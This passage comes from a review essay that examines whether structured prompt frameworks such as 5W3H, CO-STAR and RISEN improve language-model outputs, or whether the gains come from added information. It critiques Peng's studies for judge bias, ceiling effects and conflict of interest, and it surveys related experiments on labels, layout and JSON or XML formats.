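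The judge was given the instruction even when the translating model was not, so a translation could lose marks for missing a tone the model had not been asked for. The gains show that models use the information, but they don't show that the instructions described what real readers wanted. One native speaker per language also rated 160 translations. The judge's correlation with these ratings ranged from 0.82 for French to about 0.54 for Khmer, so the Khmer results are less certain.

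Describing the situation worked much better than supplying the surrounding text. Gemma 3 27B's score fell by 2.3 points on average when it was given the whole paragraph with one sentence marked for translation. The score rose by 6.5 when the model first wrote a short instruction based on the paragraph and then used it to translate the sentence. The paragraph contained the same facts in both cases, but the model evidently failed to use them until an extra step turned them into a statement about setting, readers and tone.

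### Method, time, place and length

The ablation study suggests that models need the least help with "how to do", but they can't guess an unusual choice of method. A robot experiment also shows that a test of this dimension can easily mislead. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. When failed attempts were rerun with an added sentence correcting how the robot should do the task, publicly released models succeeded in 10.2% of cases. They succeeded in 19.7% with a neutral sentence of similar length, which only told the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. Controlling robots is very different from writing market reports, but a study that adds a field to a prompt needs the same kind of neutral comparison.

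Wen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of time and place. They removed the scope from research questions, which significantly lowered the scores of most research agents. The scope included populations as well as periods and places, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Pu and colleagues' constraints likewise combine time ranges with numerical limits and methods.

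None of these studies directly tests length on its own. Yang and colleagues found that models guess format requirements more often than content or style requirements, but a preference for summaries is easier to guess than a 1,500-word limit. Length would be simple to test because a researcher can count the words without a judge.

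## Experiments comparing prompt frameworks with plain requests

Before the ablation study, Peng compared plain requests with fully structured prompts in three studies, all published in March 2026. The claim that structure itself produces the gain comes from the third. Each study used 60 tasks, with 20 each in business analysis, technical writing and travel guides. DeepSeek-V3 rated every output for goal alignment, so the weaknesses of that rating affect all the scores below.

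### Business reports and travel guides in Chinese

In the first study, three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi) answered every task from a plain request of 5 to 15 words, from a 5W3H specification in JSON and from a 5W3H specification in ordinary language. This produced 540 outputs, all in Chinese. The JSON prompts averaged 4.094, lower than the plain ones, while the 5W3H prompts in ordinary language did better overall:

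| Tasks | Plain request | 5W3H in ordinary language | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.817 | 4.500 | 0.895 |
| Technical | 4.417 | 4.783 | 0.600 |
| Travel | 4.800 | 4.533 | −0.547 |
| **All** | 4.344 | 4.606 | 0.374 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Much of the overall gain came from avoiding outputs that completed the task in the wrong direction, which score 3 on the rubric. Plain requests led to 41 such outputs out of 180, compared with 5 for 5W3H prompts.

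At least some of the business gain came from details that no model could have inferred from the plain request. One task, for example, was to design an experiment on psychological training for firefighters. The plain request produced a generic template that scored 3. The 5W3H version specified a team of 25, three 60-minute sessions a week and a budget of ¥80,000, and its output scored 5.

In travel, the plain requests already averaged 4.800, so 5W3H could have gained at most 0.2. That limit could hide a benefit, but it can't explain why 5W3H scored 0.267 lower. If Peng is right that the judge penalised small departures from the longer prompts, travellers might not have found the 5W3H guides any worse.

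When Peng excluded DeepSeek's outputs, the gap between plain and 5W3H prompts grew from 0.262 to 0.358, so DeepSeek's bias toward its own outputs doesn't explain the overall gain.

### The reversal in English and Japanese

The second study used the same three models and added English and Japanese. It also added automatic expansion of the plain requests. With the JSON prompts, there were 2,160 outputs in all. These are the average scores for the other three kinds of prompt:

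| Language | Plain request | Manually written 5W3H | Automatically expanded 5W3H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.344 | 4.606 | 4.494 |
| English | 4.489 | 4.228 | 4.233 |
| Japanese | 4.639 | 4.439 | 4.389 |

Plain requests beat both versions of 5W3H in English and Japanese, and all four differences were statistically significant. The outputs behind the Chinese gain from manual 5W3H came from the first study, so that gain is not a replication.

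The two papers describe these shared Chinese outputs differently. In the first, Peng writes that the 5W3H prompts were prose, while in the second they had headings such as "Task Goal (What)". The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 0 for every prompt according to the first paper, but 0.7 for plain requests according to the second. It is therefore unclear whether the gain of 0.262 came from prose prompts or prompts with headings, and whether extra randomness lowered the scores for plain requests.

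After the first study, Peng suggested that 5W3H helps most when a request is ambiguous, as business requests often are, and may do harm when nearly everyone wants the same thing, as in travel. The second study's results by type of task don't fit this well. The table gives the change from the plain request's score:

| Language and task | Manual 5W3H | Expanded 5W3H |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese business | +0.68 | +0.15 |
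| Chinese technical | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Chinese travel | −0.27 | +0.08 |
| English business | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| English technical | −0.02 | −0.48 |
| English travel | −0.62 | −0.45 |
| Japanese business | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| Japanese technical | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Japanese travel | −0.03 | +0.08 |

The large business gain appeared only with manual prompts in Chinese. Manual prompts did worst on travel in English, as the theory predicts, but in Japanese they did worst on technical tasks. Even in Chinese, the expanded prompts slightly improved the travel scores that the manual prompts had lowered.

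Peng nevertheless concludes that the effectiveness of 5W3H generalises across languages, citing four patterns found in all three, none of which shows 5W3H beating a plain request. Manual and expanded prompts each beat JSON and did not differ significantly from each other in goal alignment, and JSON had lower quality scores than plain requests.

Peng also suggests that models may treat English headings as a form to fill in rather than as instructions. Peng offers this to explain the English outputs' low quality scores, but it could also explain their lower goal alignment. If so, the headings had a harmful form effect.

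### Three frameworks near the top of the scale

For the third study, Peng switched to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions dating from August 2024 to May 2025. The study kept the three languages and four kinds of prompt and added CO-STAR and RISEN, for a total of 3,240 outputs. Every prompt ran at temperature 0. Without the JSON prompts, which again did worst overall, the results were:

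| Model and language | Plain request | Manual 5W3H | Expanded 5W3H | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Chinese | 4.700 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5.000 |
| Claude, English | 4.650 | 4.483 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5.000 |
| Claude, Japanese | 4.983 | 4.967 | 4.983 | 5.000 | 4.967 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 4.617 | 4.967 | 4.967 | 4.983 | 4.983 |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.400 | 4.317 | 4.933 | 4.983 | 4.983 |
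| GPT-4o, Japanese | 4.950 | 4.917 | 4.600 | 4.950 | 4.950 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 3.717 | 4.550 | 5.000 | 4.967 | 4.967 |
| Gemini, English | 4.450 | 3.950 | 4.967 | 4.950 | 5.000 |
| Gemini, Japanese | 3.700 | 5.000 | 4.917 | 4.967 | 5.000 |
| **All** | 4.463 | 4.683 | 4.930 | 4.978 | 4.983 |

The claim about structure depends on the last three columns. Peng compared them with an equivalence test, which is a better choice than the usual significance test because failing to find a significant difference may only mean that the study was too small. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference between two averages is at least as large as some margin, here 0.2 points. One test then tries to rule out a difference of +0.2 or more, and another tries to rule out −0.2 or less. If both are ruled out, the averages count as equivalent.

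All three pairs passed easily. Expanded 5W3H scored 0.048 lower than CO-STAR and 0.054 lower than RISEN, and CO-STAR scored 0.006 lower than RISEN.

However, the scale made these results almost inevitable. Scores were whole numbers up to 5, so an average of 4.978 means that at least 97.8% of the CO-STAR outputs scored 5. For RISEN the share was at least 98.3%, and for expanded 5W3H at least 93%. No prompt could have scored more than 0.022 points above CO-STAR, however much better its outputs were, so half of the test was bound to succeed. The judge gave nearly all these outputs full marks, which doesn't establish that a user would find them equally useful.

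The 0.2 margin is also wide for this scale. Manual 5W3H scored 0.220 higher than plain requests on average, and expanded 5W3H scored 0.178 higher for GPT-4o. If a difference of 0.2 between frameworks is too small to matter, then so is GPT-4o's improvement over plain requests.

### Two prompts with the same eight dimensions

The manual 5W3H scores are the main problem for the claim about structure. The expanded prompts scored 0.247 points higher than the manual ones, although both had the same eight dimensions. That difference is over four times the largest gap between the three frameworks. If dividing a request into dimensions were enough to produce the gain, the manual prompts should have scored about as well as the others.

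Manual 5W3H prompts scored lower than the plain request in five of the nine combinations of model and language. In English, they scored lower for all three models, by 0.167 for Claude, 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.500 for Gemini. In Japanese, they scored slightly lower for Claude and GPT-4o, but Gemini had by far the largest gain of any combination.

Peng's summary obscures this by grouping manual 5W3H, which scored 4.683, with the "unstructured conditions". It contrasts the averages of those conditions, 4.141 to 4.683, with those of the "structured frameworks", 4.930 to 4.983.

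The study doesn't establish why the two versions differed. In English, the averages for plain requests and manual 5W3H hardly changed between the second and third studies, despite the new models:

| English average | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.489 | 4.500 |
| Manual 5W3H | 4.228 | 4.250 |
| Expanded 5W3H | 4.233 | 4.967 |

Between the studies, Peng switched from DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen-Max for writing the expansions, so the new expansions may explain much of the improvement in English. But in Japanese the manual score also rose by about half a point, so the new models probably contributed to the improvement there.

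The judge may also have favoured the expanded prompts. The description of the method indicates that the judge saw only the short task. If so, it had to infer what a typical user would want, and a model expanding that task makes the same kind of inference. A person writing the prompt by hand might choose a less typical audience or purpose, and the judge would have no basis for rewarding an output that suited that choice.

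The expanded prompts also tended to be longer than the CO-STAR and RISEN ones, and Peng acknowledges that the study didn't control for length or the amount of information. More importantly, it had no content-matched control, such as the same facts in an unlabelled paragraph, so it couldn't have separated the effect of the layout from that of the added information, even with a scale that left more room for higher scores.

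### The larger gain for the weakest model

Expanded 5W3H raised Gemini's average by 1.006 points, Claude's by 0.217 and GPT-4o's by 0.178. Peng calls this *weak-model compensation*. In this account, a strong model can infer the missing parts of a request, while a weaker one needs the user to state them.

Here "weak" means only that a model scored poorly on plain requests. Gemini scored 3.956 on these and Claude 4.778, out of a maximum of 5, so Gemini could gain 1.044 points and Claude only 0.222. Each model gained over 96% of the points available to it. The gains would have looked almost the same if the expanded prompts had brought nearly every output up to 5.

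Peng discusses this explanation but favours compensation, partly because Gemini nearly caught up with Claude. However, a ceiling would also produce near-equal final scores. Peng's other reason is that the pattern held in all three languages, but in English Gemini started slightly ahead of GPT-4o and gained slightly less (0.517 against 0.533). Gemini's low average came from plain requests in Chinese and Japanese, which scored about 3.7, so its weakness may have come more from how it handled short requests in those languages than from its general ability.

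Tests on much smaller models suggest that a framework doesn't always make up for a model's lack of ability. *COSTAR-A* (Ohalete, Gittner and Matheny, 2025) tested CO-STAR on models with up to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The framework was less consistent on these models than on larger ones, and the small models sometimes gave incomplete or noncommittal answers. Adding a final "Answer" field with an instruction to answer improved the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

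Ohalete and colleagues limited outputs to 50 tokens (a few dozen words) and used questions such as "What is the capital of Japan?" Such a question already includes everything important, so the audience and tone fields lengthened the prompt without clarifying the request. The result doesn't show whether specifying the audience for a market report would improve a small model's output.

*Weak-model compensation* also implies that structure should matter less as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 and concludes that added structure can start to interfere once a model is capable enough. It attributes this to explicit procedures disrupting reasoning the model has already learned. This could apply to a "how to do" field that prescribes unnecessary steps, but not to a private value such as the publisher's choice of India.

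### Smaller differences between languages

Peng also reports that structured prompts made scores up to 24 times less variable across languages. The standard deviation fell from 0.470 for plain requests to 0.020 for CO-STAR and 0.019 for RISEN. But the 0.470 is the standard deviation of all nine averages in the plain-request column, so it includes differences between models as well as between languages. Taking each model separately gives a clearer comparison:

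| Standard deviation across languages | Plain request | Manual 5W3H | Expanded 5W3H | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.180 | 0.289 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4o | 0.277 | 0.362 | 0.203 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini | 0.428 | 0.527 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

The reduction for CO-STAR and RISEN is still large, but it is almost inevitable when nearly every output scores 5. The zero for Claude with CO-STAR means that all 180 outputs scored 5. Scores for manual 5W3H had room to differ, and for all three models they varied more between languages than scores for plain requests did. Dividing a request into eight dimensions therefore didn't in itself make the results less dependent on language.

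### Peng's later account and commercial interest

In the second study, 5W3H did worse than plain requests in two of the three languages, although Peng writes in *Intent Signal Theory* that the study shows the advantage of structured prompts "survives translation across three languages". The third study fits that statement better, but manual 5W3H again did worse than plain requests in English.

The same paper says 5W3H outperformed CO-STAR and RISEN on "fidelity-sensitive dimensions". The third study reported only goal alignment, and expanded 5W3H scored slightly lower on it than both other frameworks. The published results don't support the claim, though it may come from an analysis that Peng has not described.

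Peng founded the company whose platform, lateni.com, generated the expanded prompts in the third study. Peng also designed that study, wrote the CO-STAR and RISEN prompts and analysed the results, with no independent person involved at any stage. The papers disclose this, and Peng has published the prompts, outputs and scores so that others can check them. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison, which Peng lists as future work. It doesn't make the scores wrong, though, and CO-STAR and RISEN scored slightly higher than Peng's own framework.

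### Comparisons by other people

Other researchers and companies have tested different frameworks, though none of the following tests repeats Peng's design. The one with the newest models comes from a company whose own tool writes prompts in the winning format. For Prompt Builder's *We Tested 256 Prompts Across GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026), the company ran 16 work tasks in July 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the outputs without knowing which prompt had produced them:

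| Prompt | What it contained | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | One sentence | 9.56 |
| Role and context | A role, the audience and background facts | 14.95 |
| Four labelled parts | Goal, context, constraints and output format | 18.97 |
| Four labelled parts with an example | The same, plus a short sample output on another topic | 18.77 |

At each of the first two steps in Prompt Builder's comparison, the prompts gained information as well as structure, although the paper says the comparison "isolates structure". The judge saw the full task specification and gave marks for following the required format, so it could penalise an output for missing requirements that were never in its prompt.

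Results by task type suggest that this information mattered a great deal. In customer support, four labelled parts raised the average from 6.50 to 19.63. A support reply depends on the company's policy, which a model can't guess. In coding, where the request usually contains most of the facts the model needs, the average rose only from 14.38 to 18.88.

All four models gained between 8.7 and 10.6 points from the four-part prompt, so newer models still did much worse without the facts that plain requests left out. The models scored similarly on plain requests, between 8.81 and 10.19, so the test provides little evidence about whether weaker models gain more.

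Two studies by other researchers also change the prompt's content along with its structure, or don't clearly separate the two. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares raw prompts with prompts improved by a checklist of roles or rules, context and answer format. The context covers who the output is for and why the user needs it, which the raw prompt may not mention. A pilot study in *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* found that CO-STAR and two other frameworks, LangGPT and BROKE, outperformed unstructured prompts. But the researchers also refined the framework prompts repeatedly after checking their outputs, so the frameworks may not account for all of the difference.

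Tasks with little left unsaid provide a useful contrast. In Codesota's *The prompting framework tarpit* (2025), a self-published benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B classified emails, judged sentiment, extracted data and answered questions. It was correct 97% of the time with a plain prompt, and none of eight frameworks did better:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain, APE, RACE and TRACE | 97% |
| COAST and ROSES | 95% |
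| RTF | 94% |
| STAR | 80% |
| TAG | 78% |

There was little room for improvement, and with only 100 samples the drops of two or three points could be due to chance. The drops of 17 and 19 points are much less likely to be. Codesota attributes them to rigid structures that interfered with the model's data extraction. These results fit the idea that frameworks help by adding missing information, since here there was little to add. They also show that the choice of framework can matter when scores are not all at the maximum.

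*Automatic extraction of SmPC document for IDMP data model construction* compared three prompt structures for extracting information from official descriptions of medicines. CARE prompts produced the output closest to the reference text, followed by CIAEE and then RISE. CARE includes an example of the desired output, so it may have done best because of that example rather than its headings.

A framework can improve an answer without adding facts about the user, apparently by changing how the model reasons. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested a trick question in which someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Jo's earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answered wrongly when given only a role. It was right 85% of the time when Jo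 added the STAR framework, which consists of instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 100 trials right with the same short prompt, but far fewer when Jo put STAR inside a long one. The user supplied the same facts throughout, so extra information doesn't explain the improvement. STAR makes the model work out the goal before it commits to an answer. It doesn't label anything the user has said, so the improvement doesn't support Peng's claim about form. Jo had also turned off the model's built-in extended reasoning, which might have made it work out the goal first without STAR.

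## Separating the effect of structure from the effect of added information

Peng's framework comparisons changed the facts in the prompt along with their layout. A test of structure alone would give a model the same facts in several forms. For the textbook publisher's report, a researcher could start from the plain request, "analyse the online education market", and add six versions:

| Version | How the audience appears | Compare with | A difference would show |
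|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request with filler | Not stated | Plain request | An effect of length |
| Paragraph | "... for the directors of a textbook publisher ..." | Plain request with filler | An information effect |
| Separate lines | "The directors of a textbook publisher" | Paragraph | An effect of layout |
| Labelled fields | "Audience: the directors of a textbook publisher" | Separate lines | An effect of labels |
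| Meaningless labels | "Field 3: the directors of a textbook publisher" | Labelled fields | An effect of what the labels mean |
| Shuffled labels | "Country: the directors of a textbook publisher" | Meaningless labels | Whether wrong labels mislead the model |

The filler would be irrelevant text that makes the plain request as long as the full brief. The total effect of form is the difference in results between the version with labelled fields and the version written as a paragraph.

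A lower score with shuffled labels would show that labels affect the model's output, but not that correct labels help, because a wrong label adds false information. If the score doesn't fall, the values are probably clear enough without labels. For example, a group of directors is easy to distinguish from a country even when neither is labeled.

It is also difficult to put exactly the same facts in a paragraph prompt and a prompt with separate fields. In a paragraph, the phrase "for the directors, who must decide whether to launch" makes it explicit that the directors will decide, while separate audience and purpose fields leave the model to infer it. If the paragraph prompt then produced better outputs, the cause could be this extra fact rather than the format.

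Detecting a small effect of structure would take a lot of data. Suppose 90% of reports from one version pass a check and 80% from another. About 200 independent reports per version would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates were 90% and 88%, the same chance would require about 3,800 per version. Peng's studies had 180 outputs per type of prompt in each language. Using the same tasks for every version would reduce the number of reports needed, but the tasks must also be varied, because running ten tasks many times only shows what happens on those ten.

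None of the studies below runs this whole experiment on a user's request, but several make one or two of the comparisons.

### Labels, layout and length

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) separates the effects of labels, layout and length in the notes that AI agents keep. Agents that compress their notes to save space often drop who made a claim and how certain it was. Kwon wrote 60 claims in several forms and had two Claude models compress each one along with unrelated notes. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the text still presented the claim as uncertain.

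The basic form put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim. The labelled form put them on separate lines, after "SOURCE:" and "CERTAINTY:". The table gives the change in how often the uncertainty survived, in percentage points:

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From brackets to separate lines without labels | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Adding labels to those lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
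| **From brackets to labelled lines** | +15.8 | +15.3 |
| From brackets to full sentences | +19.2 | +13.4 |
| Adding a filler sentence after the brackets | +0.8 | −10.3 |

The figures for full sentences are the sum of two steps that Kwon reports separately. These sentences took the form "This came from Y. It is Z." They did about as well as labelled lines. Kwon detected no difference on either model, but the uncertainty was too large to call the two forms equivalent. Labels may therefore help by stating what each detail is, which a clear sentence can also do. The publisher's paragraph already consists of clear sentences, so labels might add little to it.

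Length didn't help on either model. The 10.3-point fall on Sonnet is doubtful because a simple program that searched for hedging words showed a rise instead. The same program showed almost no effect from labels, but it could not recognise a label such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a hedge.

Kwon's first attempt used only ten claims, all about office work. It found a difference of 3.7 points between brackets and labels on each of these models, small enough to be chance. A later run on Haiku, with 60 new claims and a prediction published in advance, found a difference of 15.6 points. However, the task was very different from writing a report. The models had to fit several notes into 25 words or fewer, so they had to leave things out. A model given a short brief doesn't have to drop the audience to save space.

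*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM ...* (Panossian, 2026) comes closest to comparing labelled fields with a paragraph. In it, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turned five accounts based on psychological theories into sets of equations. Each account appeared once as sentences of the form "With ..., if we ..., then ..." and once as lines labelled "HOLD FIXED", "INTERVENE" and "REQUIRED DIRECTION". The same phrases filled the gaps in both versions, and a public source of random numbers determined which version went in which slot.

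Panossian predicted that labels would make the two models' equations for the same account behave more alike, but the 320 sets of equations did not support this. A program that tried to recognise which equations came from the same account succeeded 46.9% to 52.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, against a target of 80%. One of the other measures favoured labels when two inputs changed at once, but the size of that gain depended heavily on how Panossian scaled the responses.

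The words "with", "if" and "then" already mark the role of each phrase, so labels had little left to clarify in these sentences. The study also measured whether two models agreed with each other, not whether either did what a user wanted.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) seems to test meaningless categories, which would make it relevant to the shuffled labels. Basu wanted AI agents to reuse a stored plan when a request needs the same steps as an earlier one. For example, "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" should share a plan. Basu's framework, W5H2, has seven fields much like those of 5W3H, but only the action and its target determine which plan to reuse.

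Basu sorted 17 kinds of request into eight "W5H2" classes by action and target, and trained a small classifier on eight examples of each class. For comparison, Basu also trained it on eight random groups. Basu then scored each version from 0 to 1 on how well its groups matched the W5H2 classes. The version trained on the W5H2 classes scored 0.784, and the one trained on random groups scored 0.492. But the random version would have scored poorly even if it had learned its groups perfectly, because those groups differed from the W5H2 classes. Grouping by target alone scored 0.805. Training on the original 17 kinds of request and merging them afterwards scored 0.841, though this took more than twice as many examples.

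This experiment shows that sensible categories are easier for a classifier to learn than arbitrary ones, but it is only weak evidence that adding headings to a prompt improves the resulting report. The classifier received the same short commands in every condition, and only the categories it had to learn changed, whereas a prompt framework changes the model's input text. The classifier also had 22 million parameters and had to learn its categories from a few examples, while a large language model can already interpret a term like "audience".

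### The same brief as JSON, XML or ordinary text

Peng gave models the eight 5W3H values both as raw JSON and as text under headings. In the second study, the average goal alignment scores were:

| Language | JSON | Text under headings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.094 | 4.606 | 0.512 |
| English | 2.450 | 4.228 | 1.778 |
| Japanese | 3.394 | 4.439 | 1.045 |

These are large differences on a scale from 1 to 5, and Peng concludes from them that structured information has to be converted into a suitable form. They don't show that structure helps, because both versions label and separate the same eight dimensions. If separating the dimensions were enough, the JSON version should have scored about as high as the version with headings.

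The two versions may also have contained different information. The second paper describes their content as the same, but the Chinese scores come from the first study, where Peng used manually simplified content for the JSON. A complete PPS file also contains version numbers and a checksum, which are useless for writing a report. Peng doesn't specify whether the judge compared the JSON outputs with the stated values or with an inferred intent.

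Peng suggests that models may have misread or skipped some fields, or taken a request written in JSON as a request to answer in JSON. Several outputs in the first study were in JSON instead of prose, which would be unsuitable for a report to a board of directors. The added information still seems to have helped where the plain request left the most unspecified. On Chinese business tasks, JSON requests scored 4.150 and plain requests scored 3.817.

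XML, which wraps each piece of text in named tags, also did worse than prose in a system that drafts responses to public tenders. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) gave the system notes on how to pitch one bid, first as prose and then as nested XML. A judge classified 23 of the 31 answers written from the prose as properly answering the question, compared with 15 of the 31 written from the XML. The rest partly or mostly restated what the customer had asked for.

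Yu and colleagues distinguish between material a model must search and material it must absorb and write from. Tags in a long form, which is the first kind, show which answer box belongs to which question. In notes about how to write, which are the second kind, tags can change what stands out. The XML put the customer in a tag at the top, and more than twice as many answers opened with the customer as the subject, as in "[the customer] requires a mechanism that ...".

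The evidence about reading isolates the effect of structure less clearly than the evidence about writing. For example, the system's success at matching staff comments to questions rose from 61% to 97.8%, but the researchers had also replaced a fixed rule about the comment's position with a model's judgment. The writing comparison changed only the format, but it covered a single tender, and the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the answers.

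The tender comparison is the closest of these experiments to a user's brief, because the notes told a model how to write a document. If the distinction holds, most of the publisher's brief is material to write from and should work at least as well in prose. But the tender notes came at the start of 155,000 characters of reference material, and eight short headings add much less markup than nested tags.

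Asking for the *answer* in JSON can also lower its quality. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve 100 hard mathematics problems. One prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two longer prompts requested the same detailed analysis, either in prose or in JSON. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed analysis in prose | Detailed analysis in JSON |
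|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The prose prompt is matched for content, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the output format. Haiku lost 28.2 points, mostly because half of its JSON answers hit the length limit. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini lost 19.3 points without hitting the limit, and recovered most of the loss when Fan let it reason in prose before converting the answer to JSON. Sonnet appeared unaffected, but this is less certain because two later runs of a JSON prompt that had scored 93% scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service.

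Lighter formatting seems to lower scores much less than JSON does. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of image editing, compared output formats under matched prompts. Free text beat JSON by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simple markup such as headings and tables scored 0.588 against 0.584 for free text. These experiments could explain part of Peng's JSON result if the models copied the prompt's format, but they don't measure what happens when a user adds headings and still wants an ordinary document.

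### Are newer models less sensitive to formatting?

Early language models could be extremely sensitive to formatting. When Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed details such as spacing and separators in prompts that contained worked examples, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks.

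Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from how answers are scored. Panossian cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025) showing that rigid rules for extracting answers can exaggerate it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports that when a prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually began its answer with a code-block marker. The scoring program could parse only 2.8% of its answers and marked 0.7% correct. Phi-4 scored 0.763 on the study's sensitivity index, compared with 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B. A person reading Phi-4's answers might have seen much less difference between formats.

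*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to the publisher's. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote short essays that had to follow between 10 and 160 rules about length, wording and paragraphs. Each set of rules appeared in four versions, as plain lines, a bulleted list, prose and a table, and a program checked whether the essays followed the rules.

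With 40 or 80 rules, four of the five models followed rules in prose about as well as rules on separate lines, with differences of 1.1 points or less. Adding headings and bullets to the separate lines usually changed compliance by about two points or less, in no consistent direction. The clearest exception was a Qwen model, which did 4.8 points worse with headings and bullets at 160 rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to the user's message often had a larger effect. At 160 rules, this raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini.

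Gemini also followed fewer of the rules when they were written as prose than as plain lines, by 18.1 points with 40 rules and 10.7 points with 80. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking. The average effect of formatting can therefore be small even when one model fails badly. However, Eliav tested layout rather than labels such as "Audience", and none of the rules concerned purpose or readers.

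Eliav also had the models look up facts in fictional encyclopaedia entries. All the formats worked almost equally well up to about 64,000 tokens (roughly 50,000 words). Beyond that, the best format depended on the model. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku found 38.3% of the facts in plain lines and 86.7% in prose. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 found 86.7% in plain lines and 66.7% in prose. Structure therefore doesn't reliably help even with looking things up, and a brief of under 100 words is far shorter than the texts where these differences appeared.

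*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) is one of the few studies that compares changing the format with adding information. It used short and long descriptions of two patients. Rewriting the main prompt as a single paragraph changed the median spread of the recommendations by at most 0.07, while using the long description instead of the short one reduced it by 0.11 to 0.21. The added information therefore affected the spread more than the layout did, though more consistent advice isn't necessarily better.

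A format's apparent benefit can also disappear on new material. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models, including Claude Opus 5, would reject flawed mechanical designs. The answer format had seemed to matter on the original items but had no consistent effect on new ones. In a further test, two models each judged 40 flawed designs in each format. They rejected 79 of 80 with one format and all 80 with the other, which left almost no room for a difference.

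### How labels could help or hurt

Labels could clarify which phrase modifies which. In "Write for the directors of a textbook publisher in India", either the publisher or the directors could be in India. "Market: India" removes the ambiguity, but so does "India's online education market". 5W3H's own label, "Where", would leave open whether India is the market, the publisher's home or the place where people will read the report. A label that settles the meaning adds information, so a fair control would be an equally clear paragraph.

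A label could also make a requirement easier to find. A model that has written 1,400 words may need to check the limit, and "Length: 1,500 words" is easier to locate than a clause in the middle of a long paragraph. This should matter more in a long brief or conversation than in the publisher's short brief. The benefit would come from structure rather than added information, because the paragraph contains the same limit.

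The tender experiment shows how structure could make the report worse by changing the emphasis. If the publisher's brief began with a prominent "Who" field, the report might open by describing the company to its own directors. Reordering the fields would test whether the label or its position caused this.

Models may also treat the brief's headings as a form to fill in, as Peng suggests they do with English headings. The reports would then be organised under purpose, audience and timing, when the directors need sections on market segments and competitors. A researcher could check this by counting how often the brief's headings reappear in the reports.

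Separating facts can also hide how they are related. Kwon found that labelled notes did worst when two sources disagreed, because both had to fit in one "SOURCE" field. The publisher would face a similar problem if the directors needed a recommendation and the finance team needed a table of costs. "Who" and "why" fields would list both readers and both purposes without showing which reader had which purpose, unless the publisher added a sentence to explain.

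### The likely size and direction of the form effect

For a short brief that states every fact clearly, the effect of form is probably close to zero with most current models, and its direction is unknown. Eliav's results suggest differences of a point or two in how many rules a model follows. These results are the best available guide to the effect of layout, but none of these studies tested labelled purpose and audience fields against an equally clear paragraph on a user's own task.

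Labels helped more when the alternative was terse and the model had to discard most of what it read. The larger harms came mainly from JSON and nested XML, or from one model's trouble with a particular format. If structure itself drives the improvement, as Peng claims, then labelling facts that a paragraph already makes clear should help substantially, but none of these experiments found that it did.

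## How the dimensions get filled in by users, models and clarifying questions

If the layout of a short brief matters little, a framework is useful mainly for the facts it brings into the prompt. The publisher can specify India by filling in a field, correcting a model's draft or answering a question.

### Users filling in the fields

An empty "Where" field can have two elicitation effects. It may remind the publisher to mention India, or it may prompt a decision that nobody has made. Suppose the company sells textbooks in both India and Kenya. The publisher can type "analyse the online education market" without noticing that the directors never agreed on a country, but can't fill in the field without choosing one. That choice may then affect other fields, such as which competitors to compare.

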